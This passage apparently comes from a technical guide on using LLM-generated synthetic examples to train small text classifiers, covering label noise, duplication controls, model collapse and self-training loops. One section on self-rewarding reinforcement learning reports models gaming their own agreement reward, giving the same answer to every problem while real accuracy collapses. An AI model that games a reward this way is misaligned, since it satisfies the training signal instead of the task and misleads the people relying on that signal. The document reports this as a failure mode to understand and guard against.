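LoRA does not always resist noise better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise* cites a 2024 study by Yeachan Kim, Junho Kim and SangKeun Lee that found it generally did. But in the 2026 study, GPT-2 trained on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped reached 73.9% accuracy with LoRA and 75.5% when training changed all the weights. The table shows the 2026 study's main results on sentiment, in percent. For these results, training changed all of GPT-2's weights, while the other two models were trained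 with a form of LoRA.

| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 20% | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 30% | 88.8 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by less than four points, and flipping 40% lowered them by between 9 and 37. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points here may be due to chance.

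These experiments all used random errors. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) tested more patterned errors on TREC, using 20% asymmetric noise, where the mistakes on a class go to a particular other class. The model still fitted the correctly labelled questions first. With this kind of noise, many similar questions still have correct labels. That may not be true when the mislabelled questions share a wording, and none of these studies tested early stopping on such errors.

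Patwa and colleagues gained 11 points by filtering, and memorisation may explain some of that gain. They trained for 100 passes, and the unfiltered errors might have done less harm with fewer passes.

### More examples also mean more training

Longer training could explain part of the 30-point gain that Patwa and colleagues found on TREC with the smaller Vicuna. They used eight examples per update, so 100 passes through 24 real questions would update the weights 300 times, compared with 1,900 times for 150 questions.

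A duplication control can test whether synthetic examples help because of their content or only because they add more training. The developer repeats the real examples until they match the mixed dataset in size, then trains a classifier on them in the same way. If this classifier does better than one trained on a single copy of the real examples, the extra training caused the gain, because the copies contain no new text. If a classifier trained on the mixed dataset does better still, the synthetic text also helped.

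Patwa and colleagues didn't include such a control, and comparing runs at a fixed number of passes can't replace it. Their comparisons with 25 real questions per class and with in-context learning don't have this problem, so the lead over in-context learning on TREC is a practical advantage, whatever caused it.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, ran the missing control with a different pair of models. They used ChatGPT to write the texts and trained BERT on them. They started with about 20 real examples, rounding up so that every class had the same number (24 in total for TREC). They tuned the learning rate and trained until the score on a validation set had not improved for 50 passes. The table shows averages over 15 runs, using accuracy for the two-class tasks and macro F1 for the others.

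| Training data | TREC | Film reviews (SST-2) | Voice commands (SNIPS) | Irony, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 43.3 | 67.5 | 80.4 | 61.9 |
| With copies of them | 49.3 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 57.1 |
| With ChatGPT paraphrases | 40.5 | 68.3 | 84.7 | 57.5 |
| With new ChatGPT texts | 63.9 | 76.1 | 89.6 | 53.6 |
| With more real examples | 80.6 | 85.8 | 94.9 | 58.7 |

On TREC, copying accounts for 6 of the 21 points gained with new texts. The other 15 are good evidence that synthetic questions can teach a classifier something that repetition can't. On irony detection, though, the new texts made BERT worse. Piedboeuf and Langlais read the examples and found that ChatGPT had trouble with the concept of irony and the informal language of tweets.

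Overall, the older methods they tested, such as swapping words or translating a sentence into German and back, did no better than copying. They concluded that earlier studies had trained their baselines too little. In one comparison with published results, better training alone raised BERT's TREC score from 79.4 to 91.6.

### The patent study

In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) applied the same control to a harder task. They classified patents for assistive technology, such as hearing aids and wheelchairs, under 64 labels, and a patent could have several labels. Their smallest training set had 165 patents, with only two or three examples for 58 of the labels. The test set had 2,051 real patents.

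Six open models with 3.8 to 12 billion weights wrote new documents for given labels, using three real patents as examples. Each produced about 22,000 to 28,000 documents. One of these models also produced a seventh set from prompts whose examples were chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The researchers removed duplicates and very short texts but did not use a label check like Vicuna's.

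The classifiers are fine-tuned versions of two pre-trained networks, BERT-for-Patents and the newer ModernBERT. The table gives micro F1, which is calculated from the pooled decisions on all labels, so common labels count for more.

| Training data | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| The same patents, repeated to match the volume | 0.678 | 0.354 |
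| Real patents with the best synthetic set | 0.702 | 0.622 |

Repetition alone accounted for 0.558 of the 0.582 increase in score that synthetic data seemed to give BERT-for-Patents. The original baseline had barely been trained. With 16 examples per update and at most ten passes, 165 patents allow 110 updates, while about 22,600 documents allow more than 14,000.

Even the remaining gain of 0.024 is doubtful. It is the difference between the best of seven synthetic sets and the control, and four of the seven scored below 0.678. Their average was 0.673. Scores also varied by nearly 0.02 between runs. Synthetic data had a higher macro F1 than the copies, 0.475 against 0.423, so it may have helped more with the rare labels.

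With ModernBERT, by contrast, repetition added only 0.040, while every synthetic set scored at least 0.558. Classifiers may differ in whether they need more updates or more varied text, so the control has to use the same classifier that the developer uses.

The paper also tested LoRA on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but reports no duplication control for it. With 165 real patents, the baseline score was 0.266. Three of the seven synthetic sets lowered it, and the best raised it to 0.348. Training with a higher rank, more passes and extra descriptions of each patent scored 0.423 without any synthetic data. The extra descriptions alone had raised the score only to 0.323, so the training settings probably mattered more than the synthetic text.

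Two of the paper's caveats affect how far to trust these numbers. The first is numerical precision. On a later computing setup, ModernBERT's baseline fell from 0.314 to 0.091 with 16-bit numbers and a faster method of calculation, and returned to its earlier level with 32-bit numbers and the standard method. The second is that scores varied widely between random seeds. With 781 real patents, five runs of BERT-for-Patents on the same data scored 0.000, 0.018, 0.115, 0.529 and 0.532, none of them close to the average of 0.239.

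Synthetic data raised the best score to 0.763 with those 781 patents. With 1,409 it raised the score from 0.637 to 0.793, and with 9,566 only from 0.876 to 0.883. The duplication control covered only the set of 165, so we can't tell how much of the gains with 781 and 1,409 patents came from extra training.

### Why the paraphrases failed

Each model also paraphrased the 165 patents, which gave about 400 usable texts. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.000 when these were added to its training data, whichever model had written them. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney increased the share of paraphrases from 10% to 100%, the score fell steadily from 0.136 to zero. They conclude that paraphrases soon exhaust the variety in 165 documents.

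Results in their appendix suggest that BERT-for-Patents may instead have scored zero because its training failed to get started. When one model rephrased each patent 100 times, giving about 16,500 texts, the classifier scored 0.673. This is very close to the 0.678 from plain copies, which suggests that the rephrasings helped mainly by extending the training. The texts came from the same 165 patents, so a lack of variety can't by itself explain a score of zero. A score of exactly zero means that the classifier never assigned a correct label, which also happened in one of the five runs on 781 real patents. ModernBERT did not collapse, and scored slightly above its baseline with the 400 paraphrases.

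### Scores that did not identify useful data

Yousefiramandi and Cooney had three language models score about 16,000 synthetic documents for technical plausibility, novelty and how well the labels fitted. The correlation between a generator's average score and the F1 of the classifier trained on its documents was 0.24. The correlation was 0.58 for the label score alone and 0.13 for plausibility alone.

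The six generators had almost the same label scores, between 4.27 and 4.42 out of 5, so the judges had little to distinguish. Correlations over so few generators are also imprecise. A weak link is to be expected more generally, because a judge reads one document at a time and could give high scores to all 20,000 documents in a set even if they were nearly identical.

Distance from the real patents was no better as a guide to the gains. With 165 real patents, synthetic sets further from the real ones in an embedding space tended to give larger gains (correlation 0.95), but with 1,409 they tended to give smaller ones (correlation −0.73). The first correlation mostly reflects the size of the synthetic sets, since the new documents were both further away than the paraphrases and 50 to 70 times as numerous.

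They also tried filtering the data with a classifier, at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The filtered data never did better than the unfiltered data, and sometimes did worse. The appendix shows that the threshold applied to the probability that a document was real, so the filter removed texts that looked synthetic, even if their labels were right. The result is therefore not evidence against the label check.

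The classifier might also have learned to look for label names, which appeared in 79% to 91% of the synthetic documents and half of the real ones. Replacing the names with a neutral marker lowered the score only from 0.702 to 0.654. When the researchers instead removed the names from the writing instructions and generated new documents, the score fell from 0.693 to 0.593. They point out that most of the gain over the original baseline remained. But 0.593 is lower than the 0.678 from copying, so this classifier did better with copies than with new documents written without label names.

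### The ratio of real to synthetic examples

To find the best mixture, Yousefiramandi and Cooney kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the synthetic share, repeating the 165 real patents as needed.

| Mixture | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Real only, repeated | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| Best mixture (20–30% real) | 0.704 | 0.519 |
| Synthetic only | 0.290 | 0.183 |

With 32-bit numbers, ModernBERT's score on synthetic data alone rose to 0.274, well below the best mixture's score. Repeated real data scored higher than synthetic data alone for both networks, although one passage in the paper says it did worse.

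A developer should keep the real examples, but the evidence for making them 20% to 30% of the mix is weaker. In the main experiment, real patents made up less than 1% of the mixed data, yet BERT-for-Patents scored 0.702, almost the same as with its best mixture, and ModernBERT scored 0.622, higher than with its best mixture. The two sets of runs may differ in other ways, but these scores suggest that the exact ratio matters less than the curve implies.

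Other studies differ on the best ratio, partly because they address different questions. *Knowledge Distillation for Low-Resource Open-source Text-to-SQL Model* (2026) used 5,000 examples in total to train a model that turns questions into database queries. The best synthetic share was 20% to 40% on specialised databases and 40% to 80% on general ones. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), performance declined gradually as model-written text replaced real text in a dataset of fixed size.

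A synthetic example removes information if it replaces a new real example, but very little if it replaces the thirtieth copy of one. The developer with 24 questions is replacing repeated copies, but that can change quickly as real data arrives. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding 500 synthetic recordings to three real ones lowered a speech recogniser's error rate on Indian English from 19.5% to 16.8% and reduced the variation between runs from 3.1 points to 0.5. Once there were about eight real recordings, training on those alone did better than training on the mixture.

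*Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) shows how the amount of training can distort comparisons between real and mixed data. The task was to find names and other identifying details in vets' notes, starting from 1,249 real notes. When synthetic notes were added and the number of passes through the data stayed fixed, the share of documents with a missed detail fell from 6.3% to 4.0%. But the largest mixture had nine times as many notes, so the model received about nine times as many updates. When the number of updates was equal, moderate mixtures only matched training on repeated real notes, and mixtures dominated by synthetic notes found the details less accurately.

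### Choosing the weight, order and length of training

The developer has 24 real and 126 synthetic questions, so the mix is 16% real. Including each real question twice per pass raises this to 28%, close to the best share in the patent study. That seems a reasonable starting point, since the real questions have reliable labels and natural wording. With 1,000 synthetic questions, the same share would require about 16 copies of each real question, and the classifier might memorise their wording.

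The program can also set the ratio of real to synthetic examples without making copies. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of object detection, draws each item in a batch from the real pool with a fixed probability and from the synthetic pool otherwise. The real examples then keep the same weight however many synthetic ones the developer adds.

Real and synthetic examples are best shuffled together. Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that this worked better for both networks than training on one kind and then the other, or alternating blocks of each. Training on real patents first and synthetic ones second did worst, and ModernBERT scored 0.06 that way with 165 patents. The second stage probably overwrote much of what the network had learned in the first.

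The length of training is harder to choose, because the usual method sets aside labelled examples that the developer can hardly spare. When Piedboeuf and Langlais had a few hundred labels, training on all of them and stopping after four to eight passes worked much better than setting some aside. With only 24, the developer could hold out one question per class, train on the other 18, and repeat this four times so that every question is tested once. Each question is then worth about 4 points of accuracy. The language model has to write new synthetic questions each time from only the 18 training questions, because questions modelled on a held-out one would make the test too easy.

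Early learning also makes errors easier to find. After a few passes, the developer can list the synthetic questions with the highest loss and read those first. The list should contain many of the scattered errors, since the model has not yet memorised them, but errors that share a pattern may be missing.

To find out what the synthetic questions contribute, the developer needs at least four runs. At eight examples per update, they would look like this:

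| Training data | Updates | What a gain over the previous run would show |
|---|---|---|
| 24 real questions | 300 | |
| 24 real questions, repeated | 1,900 | The benefit of longer training |
| 24 real and 126 unchecked synthetic questions | 1,900 | The benefit of synthetic text |
| 24 real and 126 checked synthetic questions | 1,900 | The benefit of the label check |

The second run trains the classifier on each real question more than 600 times, which may be too many. The developer should therefore save the classifier at several points in every run and compare the best version from each, using different test questions to choose those versions than to compute the final score.

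With 781 real patents, BERT-for-Patents reached 0.750 using simple word edits and 0.763 using the best model-written data. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reports a similar result for images: flipping and cropping the real pictures often worked at least as well as generating new ones.

The developer should repeat each training run with several random seeds and look at the individual scores as well as their average. With only two runs on the 781 patents instead of five, the baseline could have come out as 0.01 or 0.53, depending on the seeds.

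## Repeating the cycle and model collapse

Patwa and colleagues ran the cycle of writing, checking and fine-tuning only once. A developer may want to repeat it, because the fine-tuned model classifies better than the original and might also write and check better questions. Each new model then produces the training data for the next one, so a mistake in one round can affect every later round.

In each round, the developer can keep fine-tuning the latest model, or start again from the original weights and use the latest model only to write and check synthetic questions. The developer can also replace the old questions or add the new ones to them.

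### How a loop entrenches a mistake

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes how a network that trains on its own predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, becomes more confident in the wrong ones and harder to correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias. In a loop with a label check, a mistake that passes the check makes the next model more likely to write the same mistake and to accept it.

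Suppose a model treats 60% of founder questions, such as "Who founded Rome?", as location questions instead of person questions. The following example makes four assumptions:

- In each round, the model writes 100 founder questions, and their intended labels follow its current leaning, so 60 of the first 100 carry the label "location" and 40 carry "person".
- The check follows the same leaning but is otherwise independent. In the first round it keeps 60% of the 60 and 40% of the 40.
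- The next model learns exactly the proportions in the kept questions.
- Nothing else in the training data affects how the model treats founder questions.

| Round | Treated as location before training | Kept with the label "location" | Kept with the label "person" | Treated as location after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 48 | 9 | 84% |
| 3 | 84% | 70 | 3 | 96% |

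After three rounds, the model gets nearly every founder question wrong. Meanwhile the share of questions that pass the check rises from 52% to 73%.

The loop squares the odds in every round, which strengthens any leaning the model starts with. If the model had treated 40% of founder questions as location questions, the same arithmetic would have reduced the share to 31%, 16% and then 4%. Starting from 60%, the share would stay the same without a check, in line with Sumit and colleagues' result that training on a model's own output changes nothing on average. With the original model kept as the checker, the share would still rise, but more slowly, to 69%, 77% and then 84%.

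Correct labels from outside can reverse the drift if the developer adds them early. If the developer adds ten real founder questions labelled "person" to every round's data, the share falls to 58%, then 55%, then 50%, and continues towards zero. If the developer starts adding them in the second round, the share settles at about 86%, because by then the model's own labels outweigh the ten real ones.

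The developer's 24 questions may not include a founder question, in which case repeating them won't correct this mistake. In general, the problem is worse when labels are scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and found that the bias rose abruptly as the number of labelled examples fell.

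### Losing the rare cases

Repeating the cycle can also do harm when every label is correct. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied a series of generative models, each trained on the previous one's output, and introduced the term "model collapse" for the result. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of information about the real data. Yi and colleagues note that researchers still haven't agreed on a formal definition.

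Rare cases disappear first, and sampling alone can cause this. Suppose 1% of location questions ask about the setting of a novel, and each model writes 100 location questions to train the next. The chance that the first 100 include no such question is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the next model is trained on none and so never writes one, such questions never return. The chance of losing them rises to 53% after two rounds and 62% after three. A type that makes up 20% of the questions has practically no chance of disappearing in a round.

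In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the error stays bounded if the developer keeps the real data and adds each round's synthetic data to it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* reports that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found this in experiments with several kinds of model, including language models and diffusion models, which generate images.

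The simplest version of the mathematics concerns estimating an average. Suppose an estimate from one batch of real data has a variance of 1, and in each later round a program generates a new batch centred on the latest estimate. If the program discards the old batches, each round adds 1 to the variance, which reaches 10 after ten rounds. If it averages all the batches so far, the variance after *t* rounds is

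1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*².

The variance is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, derive this limit as a special case of a more general formula. They also note that using only the first batch would keep the variance at 1. So accumulating data limits the harm from unfiltered synthetic data but doesn't make that data useful.

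Unlike the models in these loops, the developer's classifier is trained once on filtered examples, so it goes through only one round of losses. The developer also keeps the real examples, and the classifier only has to put each question in the right class, not reproduce the full variety of questions. Model collapse over many rounds is therefore weak evidence against a single round. But a single small round can still miss a lot, since a form that makes up 1% of questions has an 81% chance of being absent from a set of 21.

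### Repeated filtering by a biased checker

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a checker filters the data in every round. Their theory uses linear regression, where a model predicts a number *y* from inputs *x* using coefficients *θ*. The checker has its own estimate of the coefficients, *θ*ᶜ, and accepts an example if *y* is close enough to the value that estimate predicts. The distance between *θ*ᶜ and the true coefficients is the checker's bias.

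After one round of generating, checking and retraining, the model's average squared error has three parts:

- **Synthetic variance** comes from the random draw of synthetic examples. It shrinks as their number grows.
- **Verification variance** is what remains of the original model's uncertainty, which came from having little real data. The check reduces it by discarding examples that don't fit the checker's idea.
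- **Verification bias** is the error that the checker introduces by favouring examples that fit its own idea.

One round improves the model when the check removes more variance than it adds bias. A slightly wrong checker can therefore help a model trained on very few examples, because that model has a lot of variance to remove. Even with a perfect checker and unlimited synthetic examples, the model still has some error after one round, because the check doesn't remove all of the original uncertainty.

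Over many rounds, the model moves towards the checker. Yi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable retraining process,

average squared distance from *θ*ᶜ after *k* rounds ≤ *ρ*²ᵏ × average squared distance at the start + sampling noise,

where *ρ* is a constant below 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter checker gets the model there faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

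For example, suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the checker's value is 11, and each round halves the gap between the model's value and the checker's. The table ignores sampling noise.

| Round | Poor first estimate | Its error | Good first estimate | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
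| Many | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Both models improve at first and then get worse. The poor model still ends up better than it started, while the good one is worse than it started after only two rounds. A developer can't tell from early gains whether a model will end up better or worse than it started.

### Experiments with informed checkers

Yi and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds for neural networks. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. In each round, the generator produced new images, a checker scored how real they looked, and the generator trained on the highest-scoring 10% for each digit.

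After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. This was fairly close to the 17.56 scored by a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, which is 120 times as much real data as the loop had. Without a checker, the images degraded severely.

But the strongest checker had learned from the 60,000 real images, and the images it selected passed some of that information to the generator. When the checker had seen fewer real images, the gains stopped earlier, and with weak checkers the images sometimes got worse. Even with the strong checker, the gains levelled off. Yi and colleagues attribute this partly to the small starting set and partly to the checker, which rejected a larger share of the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

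Their second experiment used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights, and followed the news-summary setup of Feng and colleagues, but with 15 rounds instead of one. In each round, they kept the one-eighth of the model's summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained on unfiltered summaries stayed around its starting score. Filtering against the human summaries again brought in outside information, some of it about articles whose human summaries the model had never seen.

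These results are good evidence that repeated filtering can help when the checker knows more than the generator, but they don't test a model that checks itself. The theorem suggests what would happen in that case, but what follows is an inference from it that Yi and colleagues don't prove.

If the developer keeps the original model as the checker, the loop's output should approach what that model accepts when it checks, which may be better than what it writes. Vicuna's check removed most of the wrong labels from the TREC questions it had written, so checking could improve the data at first. But the checker doesn't change between rounds, so it keeps making the same mistakes about a class. If each new model replaces the old one as checker, what the loop approaches also changes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it gets closer to the truth.

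### True labels in the minority

Amin and colleagues show that a classifier trained repeatedly on earlier models' labels may stop improving even with a steady supply of true labels. In their setting, each round adds *n* new examples. A share *α* of them carry the previous model's label and the rest carry the true one, but nothing in the data shows which labels are true. Ordinary training chooses the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of the labels collected so far. When *α* is above one half, that classifier's error can stall above zero no matter how many rounds follow.

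The proof relies on a rare kind of question. Suppose it appears on average once in every 100 examples. A first round of 100 examples with true labels has a 37% chance of not including it, so the model has to guess the label and may guess wrong. If it does, each new appearance of the question adds the wrong label with probability *α*, or the true label with probability 1 − *α*. Ordinary training follows the majority, so the mistake persists as long as the wrong labels outnumber the true ones.

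The chance that the model's labels lead from the first appearance onwards is 2*α* − 1, which is 20% if the model supplies 60% of the labels and 50% if it supplies 75%. The effect on overall accuracy is small because the case is rare. With *n* at 100 and *α* at 60%, the theorem guarantees an average error of only 0.025%, but the classifier may still be wrong on every question of that kind.

Amin and colleagues also give methods that avoid this problem. In one, any label that differs from the previous model's answer must be a true label, so the learner can focus on these disagreements to find where the previous model was wrong. In theory, this brings the error to zero for any *α* below 1, although the proof ignores how much computation the method needs.

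After one round, 126 of the developer's 150 labels (84%) come from the model. The developer knows which 24 are real and can give them more weight. Amin and colleagues show that, for estimating an average, weighting the first round's data more heavily beats equal weights when *α* is close enough to 1. However, their learner receives new true labels in every round, while the developer reuses the same 24 questions, which can't correct mistakes about cases they don't include.

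### Refining labels on real texts

A loop is safer when the texts are real and only the labels change. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) use a language model to sort a large pool of unlabelled texts into a "positive" pile and a "negative" pile, with many mistakes. They then train a classifier on the piles, use it to sort the whole pool again, and repeat this for five rounds.

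Their method never treats the piles as correctly labelled. It needs only an estimate of how many true positives each pile contains, which they get from 50 human labels. Suppose 80% of the first pile and 30% of the second are truly positive, and a new classifier marks 74% of the first and 34% of the second as positive. If it marks a share *t* of the true positives and a share *u* of the true negatives as positive, then

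0.8*t* + 0.2*u* = 0.74

0.3*t* + 0.7*u* = 0.34.

The solution is *t* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.1, so the classifier correctly labels 90% of the texts in each class. The developer can calculate this without knowing which texts are in the wrong pile. The training program uses the same idea to estimate the classifier's true loss. It limits the negative terms in that estimate because they would otherwise encourage overfitting.

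Asano and colleagues tested this on six tasks. On the three easier tasks (detecting fake news, Romanian satire and unsafe replies), accuracy generally rose over the five rounds. Using 50 human labels worked about as well as knowing the exact share of positives in each pile. An older method that accepts only confident labels did well on fake news but poorly on the other two.

The refinement method improved GPT-4o's labels on two harder tasks, classifying patents on green plastics and predicting how strongly molecules bind to a coronavirus protein. The labels got worse when GPT-4o criticised and revised them itself. The refinement method worked on the molecule task even though only about 55% of the initial labels were right, but it made little improvement in one of the fake-news tests, where about 60% were right at the start. Initial accuracy alone therefore doesn't predict whether the method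 will work.

*LLM推定ラベルと弱教師あり学習による反復的アノテーション更新* (2025), a shorter paper in Japanese by the same researchers, compared this refinement method with ordinary training on the same model-made labels. Ordinary training became less accurate over successive rounds, while the refinement method improved in most cases. This is the most direct evidence here that repeating the cycle with ordinary training can make a text classifier worse.

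The equations assume that the positives in each pile resemble positives in general. If the language model puts all the sarcastic reviews in the wrong pile, that assumption fails, and the method may preserve the mistake. The method also needs real texts, so the developer can't use it until the service has collected some questions. At that point, getting 50 human labels would take only modest effort.

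### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Recent work on language models has mostly studied these loops in reinforcement learning. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a problem many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. Each update changes the model whose answers determine the next majority, so the loop repeats much faster than when the model writes a new dataset each time.

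*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a single problem. It uses "exploration" to mean any pressure that keeps the model producing several different answers. Without enough exploration, the model almost always settles on the answer that was most likely at the start, as in the founder example. If exploration treats all answers alike, the correct answer can survive among the samples, but the answers keep their order of likelihood, so a wrong answer that starts out most likely remains so.

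They also find that collapse is easiest to prevent early. In a simplified setting with six possible answers, the strength of exploration needed to prevent it rises from 0.17 when the model is undecided to 0.30 once one answer has half the probability. In an experiment on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right. But it lowered single-attempt accuracy, which matters most for a classifier that gives one answer.

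A model can also maximise its agreement with itself without solving the task. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that in long training runs, the self-assigned reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on separate test problems collapsed. The easiest way to earn the full reward is to give the same answer to every problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models whose reasoning stayed mostly orderly but which consistently gave a wrong final answer.

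The developer's quota for each class offers some protection against the crudest version of this. A classifier that answered "location" to everything would reject every question written for the other five classes, so their quotas would never fill. The quotas wouldn't reveal a mistake confined to one kind of question.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes early success followed by collapse when models reward themselves, but reports that small datasets prevent it. This result may not apply to the developer's loop, which writes new questions, because it comes from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems.

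Repeated training can fail even with a reliable outside check. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on programming problems, with a grader that tested each solution. In one long run, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. Lin attributes the fall to training that narrowed the model around patterns that had earned rewards and overwrote its broader programming ability.

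Lin ran chains of ten short training runs, each starting from the result of the one before, and found that stopping runs early helped. The final models solved 11.8% of problems on average when runs had a fixed length, and 22.2% when each run stopped near the previous run's peak and passed on its best version. The second figure comes from only three chains, with a plausible range of 14% to 28%.

### Running a second round

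Before starting a loop, the developer should test whether repeating the cycle does better than a larger first round. If two rounds would produce 252 synthetic questions, the fair comparison is a classifier trained once on 252 questions from the original model, using the same number of updates. Otherwise, a gain from having more data could look like a gain from repetition.

If the second round still seems worthwhile, the 24 real questions should stay in the training set and in both prompts, with enough weight that the synthetic questions don't swamp them. New synthetic questions should be checked for duplicates and then added to the old ones instead of replacing them. Starting each round from the original weights is also sensible, because mistakes can then reach the next model only through the data, where a person can find them.

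Each round also needs some judgement from outside the loop. A person could label a random sample of new questions before the check runs, as in the first round, and then look at the questions that the old and new models classify differently to see what the latest training changed. The random sample is still necessary because both models may make the same mistake. Once the service opens, labelled questions from real users are even better, because they can include cases that the model never wrote.

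The developer should decide when to stop by testing the classifier on real, human-labelled questions kept out of both training and the prompts. Agreement between the writing and checking steps can't replace this test, since it rises in the founder example while the classifier gets worse. The developer should look at accuracy for each class as well as the average, because a loop can ruin one class while improving the others.

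Small test sets make it hard to decide whether to run another round. With 100 test questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but if the new model corrects nine mistakes and makes three new ones, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in seven. A developer with only 24 labelled questions can't measure such changes, and should normally stop after one round until real questions arrive.

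## Deciding whether the method suits a task

Even a single round is worth running only on some tasks. Synthetic examples have helped most where a language model classifies poorly from an instruction alone but can still write usable text for each class, and least where prompting already works well.

### Gains by language and task

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* provides the broadest evidence. Pecher and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write and screen texts in 11 languages. They classed Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh as low-resource, Hebrew, Indonesian, Swahili and Thai as medium-resource, and English and German as high-resource. The tasks were sentiment (two classes), topic (seven) and intent (ten) classification, plus sarcasm detection in English only.

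For each class, the writing prompt contained a description and ten human-labelled examples. Llama wrote 200 texts per class, or 100 for sarcasm. The researchers then fine-tuned XLM-R on the texts. They also put some of the texts into the prompts of small language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned those models with LoRA. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows how many points of accuracy the smaller models gained over the 70-billion-weight Llama that wrote the texts, averaged over the first three tasks, with an 8-billion-weight Llama as the small language model.

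| Use of the synthetic texts | Low-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning XLM-R | 13 | 5 to 6 |
| Examples in a small model's prompt | 15 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning a small model with LoRA | 18 | 11 |

Training on about 50 synthetic texts in total was usually enough for a classifier to outperform the language model that wrote them, but XLM-R needed 100 to 150 to do so reliably in English and German.

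However, the generator was a weak baseline because its classification prompt only listed the class names. Its writing prompts had included ten human examples per class, so on the intent task the smaller models benefited indirectly from 100 human labels that were missing from the generator's classification prompt. Including those examples in that prompt would have made the comparison fairer and probably closer, since the small models generally did best with just two examples per class in their prompts.

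The results also depended heavily on the task. In sentiment classification, the fine-tuned XLM-R never beat the generator. It stayed 5 points behind in high-resource languages and came close in low-resource ones only after training on all 400 texts. In topic classification, training on synthetic texts improved results by up to 5 points in low- and medium-resource languages but did not improve them in high-resource ones.

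The smaller models beat the generator on intent classification with only one or two texts per class, and the gains reached 40 points in low-resource languages and 30 in high-resource ones. The generator saw only the terse intent names, so part of this gain probably came from learning what the names meant. On English sarcasm, XLM-R beat the generator by 12 points of F1, but more texts hardly changed its score.

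When trained on up to about 100 texts, XLM-R did about as well with synthetic texts as with human-labelled ones. Beyond that, adding human-labelled texts kept improving the results, while results with synthetic texts levelled off. With 400 texts, human-labelled ones did better by up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in high-resource ones. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the synthetic texts, and they used no method to increase it.

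Training on synthetic texts was also less stable than training on human-labelled data, and runs more often ended with accuracy below random guessing. Accuracy sometimes fell when the number of texts rose from 150 to 200, perhaps because the batch size doubled at about that point. The researchers searched for good settings for every language and dataset size, which a developer with 24 labels can hardly do.

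A small classifier can need much less computing time than the generator, even where it is no more accurate. A full experiment took 15 hours of graphics-card time with the generator and ten minutes with XLM-R, including training. Fine-tuning a small language model instead took 10 hours, which loses most of the time saved.

Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, found a similar split between tasks across 32 datasets in eight languages. They trained simple classifiers on texts written by three language models. On three of the four tasks, these classifiers matched or beat open models prompted without examples. On sentiment, prompting GPT-4 worked better than training the same kind of classifier on all the real data. FastFit, a fine-tuning method for small datasets, beat GPT-4 by more than 5 points on two tasks when trained on ten real examples per class, so such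 a method is worth trying before generating any text.

### Subjective classes and unstated rules

People agree more readily on whether a question asks for a place than on whether a remark is funny. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a task's subjectivity affects how useful synthetic data is. Fifty-four crowd workers compared ten tasks in pairs and said which of each pair was more objective. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 texts per class, then trained BERT on either real data or an equal amount of synthetic data. GPT-3.5 is old, so the differences between tasks matter more than the scores. The table gives the macro F1 (%) for six of the tasks, from least to most subjective.

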